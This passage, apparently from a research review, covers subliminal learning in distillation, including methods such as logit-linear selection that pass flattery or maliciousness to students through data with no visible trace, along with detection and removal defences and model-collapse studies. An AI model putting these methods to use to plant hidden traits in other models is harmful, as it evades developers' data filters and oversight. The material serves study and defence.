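Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty increased hidden transfer, even though it kept the student closer to the original model. After 10,000 lists, a rank-128 student with this penalty named cats 78% of the time, while one without a penalty never did.

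Feng and colleagues' explanation is that the student can fit the teacher's numbers in two ways. It can memorise individual lists, which takes many small, unrelated changes, or it can become more like a model that loves cats, which is one simple change that makes all the lists slightly more probable. A penalty discourages the first way. In the rank-128 student, the penalty reduced the effective number of directions in the change from about 37 to 1.4. The strongest direction alone made the student name cats 72% of the time.

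More data has a similar effect, because each new list adds to what the student must memorise, while the same simple change works for all of them. Repeating old lists adds nothing to memorise. After 40 passes through 10,000 lists, high-rank students still named cats less often than students that had seen 25,800 different lists twice. With 500,000 lists, students of every rank acquired a strong preference for cats, and so did the fully fine-tuned student. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that a small model that handles both images and text acquired a stronger preference for pandas as the number of examples grew.

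The explanation is still a hypothesis, and some results complicate it. A student fully fine-tuned on a million lists named owls 86% of the time, although its change was spread over nearly 2,000 directions. The lowest rank isn't always the best either. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment in which a student learns to answer in French when a question contains a female name. This trait transferred best at ranks 3 to 8 and not at all with full fine-tuning. They suggest that a lower rank helps until it is too low to hold the trait. Transfer also depends on how the teacher gets its trait. When a steering vector supplied it, transfer was about the same at every rank, and full fine-tuning transferred the trait with only 10,000 lists.

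### Does the optimiser matter?

Nief and colleagues produced subliminal learning with plain gradient descent once they had found a suitable learning rate. Blank and colleagues had argued that it needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the update to each weight. They found that in plain gradient descent, the very large gradients of a few LoRA weights overwhelm the small, consistent push towards the trait.

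Feng and colleagues' tests help to reconcile the two. They gave two rank-8 students the same 4,500 updates of plain gradient descent, at 15,000 times the learning rate they used for Adam. The student that saw 100,000 different lists acquired the preference, but the one that saw 10,000 lists 30 times didn't. Training with Adam on the same repeated data did transfer the preference. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) saw transfer in a model of 160 million parameters even when they combined plain gradient descent with full fine-tuning. An adaptive optimiser therefore makes transfer easier to get, especially with little data, but isn't required.

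Tuning also weakens one argument for the steering-vector account. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, vectors for rabbits and frogs had no effect on the original model, and students didn't acquire those preferences. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with the same model, both preferences passed strongly at rank 1, though only within a narrow range of learning rates. Feng and colleagues used a single random seed for these students, so the result needs repeating. Still, some traits that seem unable to pass may have failed to do so only because the training settings were wrong.

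### Transfer between different models

With better settings, some transfer also appears between different models. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists of numbers, generated by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

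Tang and colleagues tested which shared features matter, using small models whose pretraining is public. They trained many students at different settings and counted how many gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the median gain among those students, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
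|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the last row has 774 students, when chance alone would rarely have produced more than 229. Transfer therefore does not require shared initial weights, although Cloud and colleagues' guarantee applies only to models that share them. But the typical gain is tiny, and many of the strongest results between Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the students' language ability.

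Tang and colleagues saw much more consistent transfer with on-policy distillation. Even after they removed animal references from the students' text, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student picked up more of the preference than it did from a teacher made from its own base model.

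Much of this transfer isn't hidden in the same sense, because a student that learns from probabilities can simply learn that its teacher favours the word "bear". The text didn't mention bears, but words related to the animal were among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens over a hundred times as often as they were among the original model's. In tests that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, transfer dropped sharply once the researchers left animal names out of the loss. Almost none remained between a 160-million-parameter Pythia teacher and a 410-million-parameter Pythia student.

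A trait can also pass through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students trained only on their own answers and a judge model's scores for them picked up the judge's preference. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge was a different model with the same preference.

### Preferences carried by ordinary prose

Hidden traits pass between model families more readily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Draganov and colleagues (2026) had a teacher with a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom or Catholicism, answer everyday requests, then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the preference. Students from other families still acquired it from the remaining answers, an effect the researchers called phantom transfer. Filtering data for references to a trait therefore can't guarantee that a student won't acquire it.

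Unlike random-looking numbers, prose can carry meaning. Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 answers from the teacher that favoured Catholicism contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they generated new answers and had a different model filter them, rank-1 students named Catholicism about half as often. Subtle traces of meaning therefore seem to account for a good part of the effect. They would also explain why the effect crosses model families, since "reverence" has religious associations in any language model, while a link between "cat" and a particular number arises by chance in one model's weights.

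### Choosing examples instead of writing them

A preference can pass even when the teacher writes nothing. Logit-linear selection, introduced by Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026), starts from an existing preference dataset, in which each prompt p comes with a preferred reply r⁺ and a rejected reply r⁻. The teacher scores each pair with and without an instruction s, such as "You really love owls":

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

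Here π is the probability the teacher gives to a reply. Suppose the preferred and rejected replies have log-probabilities of −40 and −38 without the instruction, a difference of −2, and −41 and −40 with it, a difference of −1. The score is −1 − (−2) = 1. The instruction made both replies less likely, but it lowered the log-probability of the preferred reply by less. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores and trains the student on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones.

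Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the result by a regularity in language models. The log-probability of a reply is roughly the dot product of one vector, a(s), which depends on the instruction, and another, b(p, r), which depends on the prompt and reply. The score then becomes

w ≈ [a(s) − a(none)] · [b(p, r⁺) − b(p, r⁻)]

Each high-scoring pair therefore points slightly in the direction the instruction would move the model. A student that learns the preferences in thousands of these pairs moves in that direction too, even if no single pair has anything to do with owls.

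Hu, Koyejo and Potts applied the method to more serious traits. A one-billion-parameter model selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, once with an instruction to flatter the user and once with an instruction to be malicious. Training on the selected pairs made that model and four unrelated ones more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on random pairs did. Feng and colleagues found that regularisation strengthens this kind of transfer too, up to a point. DPO penalises moving away from the original model. Raising the penalty's strength from 0.04 to 0.16 increased the transfer, but raising it to 0.64 undid some or all of that increase.

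### Finding a trait nobody has named

A developer who knows which trait to look for can easily test a student for it, but Zhao and Zhong found that a narrow test can miss a shift towards a related trait. Several methods published in autumn 2026 are designed to detect traits that the developer hasn't identified in advance.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts search for the instruction that best predicts the data, which in theory is the one the teacher was given. Their method, SALVE, first replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and tunes them until the original model predicts the numbers as well as possible. The vectors aren't words, so the researchers then ask the model to repeat its system prompt. They build up the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

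In 18 of 20 runs on numbers from teachers instructed to love a particular animal, the prompt SALVE recovered named the right animal. The best earlier method tested succeeded in 7 runs, and the others in none. On average, SALVE's prompts closed about three quarters of the gap in predictive loss between Qwen's default prompt and the teacher's real instruction. When the numbers were mixed with neutral ones, SALVE's prompts began to name the animal at about the same dilution at which the data began to affect a student.

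SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector, perhaps because no short instruction describes such a change well. On pairs chosen by logit-linear selection, it worked for most models but not in every run. One prompt it recovered from the malicious set began "Imagine you're a malevolent AI", but the one it recovered from the flattery set with Qwen2.5-7B specified only a friendly, playful tone.

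Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, try to identify the topic of a bias from ordinary prose. They turn each answer into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and subtract the embedding of an unbiased model's answer to the same prompt. They then average these differences over the whole dataset and find the 20 terms closest to the result. They count the method as successful if any of those terms is related to the bias.

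When Jürß and Liò knew which model had written the data, and so could compare it with an unbiased copy, they found the bias 97% of the time and wrongly reported another of the biases they were testing 7% of the time. When they didn't know the model, these rates were 57% and 11%. Many of the errors were mix-ups between similar topics, such as Ronald Reagan and Stalin. The method reveals a topic but not whether the teacher was biased for or against it. It was also tested only on datasets in which a biased teacher had written every answer, whereas real training data is usually a mixture.

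Other methods examine the trained student. Using a technique called the weight lens, Amjith and colleagues identified nearly every student's trait from the weights of that student alone, including traits that never appeared in pictures generated with the students' help.

### Removing or blocking the trait

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, compare several students of one teacher. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several kinds of data from the teacher, such as numbers, code and summaries. Each run changes the weights by some amount Δⱼ. A trait that the teacher puts into everything should appear in all these changes to about the same extent, while each skill should appear strongly in some and weakly in others. Their estimate of the trait's direction is

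û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how much the changes vary around that average. For example, suppose that across three datasets the changes contain 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 units of the trait and 5, 2 and 2 units of a skill. On average there is three times as much of the skill. But its variance is 2, while the trait's is 0.0067. Multiplying by S⁻¹ here amounts to dividing each average by its variance, which gives 150 for the trait and 1.5 for the skill.

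The developer can subtract the part of a student's change that lies along this direction. Egan and colleagues estimated the direction from nine datasets and applied it to a student trained on a tenth. In every task where they measured performance, some amount of subtraction removed the animal preference while preserving performance. A very large adjustment made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, revealing the trait. But the calculation always gives some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person still has to interpret it. The method also needs a trait that appears consistently across datasets. The researchers tested only animal preferences in one model with rank-8 LoRA, and they did not establish whether the method would find a trait that appears only under certain conditions.

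Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, try to block the trait during training without needing to know what it is. They add a penalty for departing from the original model's next-token probabilities, which stays at full strength for the first of three passes through the data and then fades to zero. Across five models, the penalty reduced the average rise in the probability of the teacher's preferred animal.

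| Training data | Rise without the penalty | Rise with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists | 3.0 points | 0.2 points |
| Reasoning traces for school maths | 3.3 points | 0.9 points |

The penalty barely changed the students' average gain in maths, which was 22.2 points with it and 23.0 without, but it reduced Llama 3 8B's gain by 7.3 points. Paraphrasing the prompts and freezing some of the layers worked less consistently. Applying the penalty only at the end of training worked poorly, perhaps because the student had already acquired the trait.

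This seems to contradict Feng and colleagues, who found that penalties strengthened transfer. The most likely reason is that the penalties act on different things. A weight penalty lets the student reproduce the teacher's unusual choice of numbers if it does so through a simple change to its weights, while Yanagisawa and colleagues' penalty discourages the student from reproducing that choice at all. They didn't test this explanation, and DPO's penalty, which also concerns probabilities, helped or hindered transfer depending on its strength. Feng and colleagues also chose the strength of the weight penalties to maximize transfer, while Yanagisawa and colleagues were trying to prevent it.

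A defence is of little use if it also blocks what the developer wants to teach. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) therefore tests defences on data that carries both a useful skill and an unwanted trait, and measures how much of each the student acquires.

### What carries over to ordinary distillation

In these experiments, researchers usually instruct the teacher to love one animal and to let that love affect every answer, and the student trains only on that teacher's output. Ordinary teachers have weaker and more varied preferences, and their output contains much else to learn. Yanagisawa and colleagues' reasoning traces are closer to normal training data than number lists are. Without the penalty, training on these traces raised the animal's probability by 13 points in Gemma 3 4B but by about one point or less in each of the other four models.

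Ordinary distillation uses enough data for hidden transfer to be a concern. DeepSeek trained R1's students on about 800,000 samples, while full fine-tuning on 500,000 number lists passed on a preference for cats. But those students started from Qwen and Llama models and R1 started from a DeepSeek model, so any signal specific to R1's weights would probably have passed weakly. Preferences that show in R1's prose could have passed more easily.

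Hidden transfer is more likely when a developer distils several specialists into one student, because the models usually start from the same weights and the student may learn from the specialists' full output probabilities. Feng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings on regularisation hold for on-policy distillation of a model into itself.

Most of the evidence also concerns harmless preferences. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably pass on misalignment in the models they studied, although others have passed it on with different models or with selected preference data.

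Testing the teacher is only a partial safeguard. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that included statements of that preference. When the statements came at the beginning of each document instead of the end, the teachers preferred bears about as strongly but passed on much less of the preference. Tests of the student need a control, such as a second student trained on neutral data from the same source. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that training on neutral data could also raise or lower the probability a model gave to an animal, especially if the model already favoured that animal.

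## What happens when students become teachers?

If each student teaches the next, small losses might add up. This already happens when researchers use R1's students to teach other models, and when developers collect model-written text from the web for pretraining. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied generations of models, each trained mostly or entirely on the previous one's output. They call the result model collapse. The models first lose rare content, and later their output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

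Several kinds of error can build up when each student teaches the next. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, or training may not find the best fit. But the error from training on a finite sample is enough on its own to cause collapse.

### Refitting a distribution to its own samples

Start with a normal distribution whose variance is 1. Draw 100 samples, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 samples from that one, and so on. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is

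σ̂² = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of the n samples. Samples lie closer to their own average than to the true one, so this estimate is too low by a factor of (n − 1)/n on average. With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation. It is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 after ten generations and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 after 100.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance at 1. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance of each chain still goes to zero. The average stays at 1 because a few chains whose variance grows offset the many whose variance shrinks. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance, so random ups and downs gradually reduce a typical chain's variance. After 100 generations, the median chain has a variance of about 0.36 with the correction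 and 0.13 without it.

This kind of collapse is slow when each generation is fitted to many samples. With a million samples per generation, the expected variance would take about a million generations to fall to 37% of its original value. If real models collapse within ten generations, something other than the loss of variance in a well-fitted distribution must be the cause.

### Why rare cases vanish first

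Part of the answer is that rare items can disappear long before the distribution as a whole has changed much. Suppose a model only counts how often each word occurs, then writes a new text of the same length by drawing words at those frequencies. A word that occurred once has about a 37% chance of not being drawn. The next model then gives it a probability of zero, so it can never return. For a word that occurred m times in the original text, the chance of surviving k generations is approximately

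1 − exp(−m gₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ)

Suresh and colleagues derive this formula, which gives these chances:

| Occurrences in the original text | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

Common words also fluctuate in frequency, but rarely to zero. Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare events often concern marginalised groups, and *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that languages with little training text may be affected earlier and more severely.

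Counting the images in each category can miss losses within a category. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained a chain of image generators on pictures of clothing. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

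Rare words disappear from a chain of models when they happen not to be sampled. A student that learns from the teacher's full probabilities should lose fewer of them, because even a word with a probability of one in a million appears in its training target. Chains that run through the web or a closed model pass on only text, so they don't have this advantage.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

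Shumailov and colleagues tested a chain of language models using OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, and fine-tuned the next copy on those continuations. When later rounds included none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points from an initial 34. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original text, the models got only slightly worse.

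The researchers generated the text by searching for likely continuations instead of sampling. This kind of search narrows the output even in a single round, as it did for Kim and Rush's translation students, so the researchers' chain may have collapsed faster than one that used ordinary samples.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected to a different part of the design. Most collapse studies throw away the old data at every step, whereas the web keeps it. They compared the two cases in a linear model, where each generation fits d coefficients to T examples and then writes new answers with noise of variance σ². After n generations, the test error is

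replacing old data: n × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

accumulating data: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

When new data replace the old, each generation adds its own noise to the noise it inherited. When data accumulate, generation i contributes only 1/i of the training set, so its noise adds just 1/i² of the first model's squared error. After 100 generations, the squared error is 100 times the first model's if data are replaced and 1.63 times if they accumulate. With accumulation, it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, times the first model's. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) notes that accumulation works without anyone having to distinguish real data from synthetic data.

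Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on simple children's stories. Replacing the data raised the loss with each generation, while accumulating it left the loss the same or lower. Accumulation also gives later models more text, so they ran a control in which the training set grew just as fast but was entirely synthetic. Those models still got worse, though more slowly. With pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared.

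*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) appears to contradict this result, but it uses "collapse" to mean error that stops falling, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean error that grows without limit. The paper proves, again for a linear model, that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data eventually stops more data from reducing the error. A chain's error can stay bounded and still stop falling, which would be costly for a developer who is paying for ever larger training sets. *Position* (2025) describes the same dispute over how much real data a chain needs, contrasting warnings that almost all synthetic data must be removed with findings that error stays bounded even as the human share of the web shrinks towards zero.

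Accumulation doesn't always prevent collapse either. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it does under standard statistical assumptions, but also constructs artificial cases in which those assumptions fail and collapse can happen arbitrarily fast.

### How much fresh data is enough?

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained chains of models on fresh human text mixed in different proportions with text sampled from the previous model. One chain used a simple model that counts three-word sequences in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and ran for 12 generations. Another used OPT-125m on Wikipedia text and ran for 10. Rare words here are those outside the 1,000 most common.

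| Fresh text per generation | Rare words kept, word counts | Perplexity, word counts | Rare words kept, OPT-125m | Perplexity, OPT-125m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | × 7.7 | 59% | × 2.2 |
| 10% | 49% | × 2.8 | 69% | × 1.4 |
| 30% | 75% | × 1.6 | 81% | × 1.2 |
| 50% | 86% | × 1.3 | 89% | × 1.1 |

Even a little fresh text stopped the decline, and more of it let the chain settle at a higher level. The 10% of fresh text contained only 15% of Darwin's rare words, so copying evidently preserved many of the others between one fresh sample and the next. Le could predict the word-counting model's losses to within three percentage points from sampling alone. Without fresh text, OPT-125m kept 59%, far more than the 33% that calculation predicts, probably because every generation started again from the original pretrained weights, which supplied some of the missing words.

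Other work from 2026 also finds that more fresh data limits drift, but doesn't settle how much is needed. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a chain of diffusion models, a type often used to generate images, drifted steadily with 10% fresh data and stayed stable with 90%. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves that a chain stays within a limited distance of a stable point once the ratio of human to synthetic data passes a threshold. Le's results show no sharp threshold, and a developer who cares about rare words would want more fresh data than one who cares only about average loss.

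A chain can also improve if it keeps its old data and receives new real data every round. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, prove that the distance from the true distribution after t rounds then shrinks at least as fast as roughly

t^(−min(p, α))

where α is the real share of each round's new data and p describes how fast the model would learn from real data alone. If p is 0.5, then 1,000 rounds cut this bound by a factor of about 32 when 60% of the new data are real, but only by a factor of 2 when 10% are. The real data also have to be representative. If they have a constant bias, the chain converges on the biased distribution.

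### Filters that add information and filters that don't

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. DeepSeek, for instance, kept only correct answers to the reasoning problems it used for R1's students. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed chains in which a verifier, such as a person or a stronger model, accepts or rejects each output. In their linear model, filtering pulls the student towards the verifier's beliefs.

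Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the verifier's estimate is 9, and each round halves the gap between the model's estimate and the verifier's. A model that starts at 12 moves to 10.5, 9.75, 9.38 and 9.19. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 after two rounds, then rises towards the verifier's error of 1. A developer who stopped after two rounds would therefore have a model more accurate than the verifier.

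Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the best 10% of its own output, chosen by a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits. Its FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. Without the filter, the images deteriorated badly, and weaker verifiers brought smaller gains or eventual decline. A small language model also improved at summarising news over 15 rounds, but its filter compared the summaries with human-written ones, so human information still entered the chain through the choice of examples.

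Choosing examples because they look typical can remove most rare words. When Le kept the half of OPT-125m's output to which the model assigned the highest probability, only 5% of rare words survived, compared with 57% for a random half. The model's own probabilities contain no new information about which outputs are right. Filtering for correct answers adds some, though a single round barely helped Kim, Shrestha and colleagues' base model.

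### Biases that grow as text is passed along

Models can also distort text without any retraining, as people do in the game of telephone. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tested this over chains of 50 steps. The researchers gave a model a human-written text to rephrase, continue or take inspiration from, then gave each result to a fresh copy of the model. They measured the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and looked for attractors, which are levels of these properties that texts approach wherever they start.

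If each step removed only 10% of the difference between a text and the attractor, a test of one step could easily miss the change, but after 50 steps only about 0.5% of the difference would remain. The texts often ended up significantly different from how they were after one step. The pull toward the attractor was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger when the instructions were more open-ended. Fine-tuning a model could move its attractors and change their strength.

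Perez and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which chains of models favoured much the same content as chains of people do, including gender stereotypes, threats, social information and negative news over positive. These models were not learning from one another, so the experiments can't show how such biases would grow in training. But they suggest that a chain of teachers and students would drift towards particular kinds of content as well as lose variety.

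Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, found that language models trained this way could learn concepts missing from their own data, but that their performance on shared tasks also grew more alike. Developers deliberately set up a similar exchange when they merge several specialist teachers into one student.

### How a student can outperform its source

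A student can outperform its teacher by leaving out the teacher's random mistakes. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained models on records of human chess games. A model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 played at a level of about 1,500 when it nearly always chose the move to which it assigned the highest probability.

Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the rest divide evenly among six different mistakes. A model that copies these frequencies exactly plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, it plays that move 73% of the time, and near zero it always does. The model then acts like a majority vote, so if 45% of the players make the same mistake, it plays that mistake. For the model to outplay the players, their errors therefore have to differ. A model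 trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't outplay them, which the researchers attribute to less variety in the games.

Students sometimes outperform teachers with the same architecture. In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello and colleagues trained new networks from random weights to match such a teacher, and the students did better in both image classification and language modelling. Some of the improvement remained even when the researchers scrambled the teacher's probabilities for the wrong answers, which supports the view that soft targets also act as a regulariser. A student that can't reproduce every quirk of its teacher may also lose some of the teacher's errors.

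Using students as teachers works only up to a point. Le cites work in which repeated self-distillation pushes a network towards an ever narrower function, and compares this to the narrowing in model collapse. Closer copying can also remove a student's advantage over its teacher, as it did for Stanton and colleagues' students and for the larger language models that briefly had a lower loss than their teachers.

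A student can also outperform its teacher because it was more capable to begin with. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model about as strong as GPT-2. They compared this student with its weak teacher and with a copy of GPT-4 trained on correct answers, and measured how much of the gap between those two the student closed. For example, if the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the copy 90, the student has closed half the gap. This measure differs from the gap recovery rate used elsewhere because the teacher's score is the bottom of the gap.

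Across a range of language tasks, ordinary fine-tuning on the weak teacher's answers closed about a quarter of the gap between the teacher and GPT-4 trained on correct answers. It closed nearly 80% when the loss also rewarded GPT-4 for keeping its own confident answers where the teacher disagreed. The results were much weaker for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. GPT-4 could already do the language tasks, and the teacher's answers mainly showed it what the task was. If it trained long enough to learn the teacher's mistakes too, it could do worse.

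### When a chain degrades, holds steady or improves

A chain of models, each trained by the one before, can score better and still be collapsing. Choosing the likeliest chess move improves play by discarding unlikely moves, but choosing the likeliest word also discards rare words. Such gains are also hard to repeat. Once a model nearly always plays its likeliest move, its games contain little disagreement for the next student to average out. A student that is no more capable than its teacher also has no hidden ability for the teacher's weak answers to bring out.

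A chain of models in which each trains the next degrades if each generation learns only from samples of the previous one's output, and it degrades faster if a filter favours typical samples. Quality can hold roughly steady if the original data stay in the training set or if each generation gets enough fresh data. Lasting improvement needs a continuing source of information, such as new human data, a reliable verifier, or reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The quality of that source then limits how much the models can improve.

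Material with a simple structure may not degrade over generations. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a mathematical model in which generations of learners, each trained on data from the last, settle on a stable, well-structured set of data. This may not carry over to real text, which has far more irregular content that could be lost.

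It also matters whether a student inherits its teacher's weights. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained chains of OPT-125m on statements about where they lived, 30% of them fresh. When nobody moved, models that continued from their predecessor's weights accumulated facts, and in later generations they recalled 65% of the total. Models that restarted from the original weights recalled 19%, and models trained only on fresh statements recalled 55%.

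When 40% of the people moved between generations, the inheriting chain's accuracy fell to 28%. It gave an outdated city for 21% of the people, compared with 8% for the restarting chain. Inheritance also made models worse at predicting rare words in research abstracts, apparently because they gradually lost what they had learned in pretraining.
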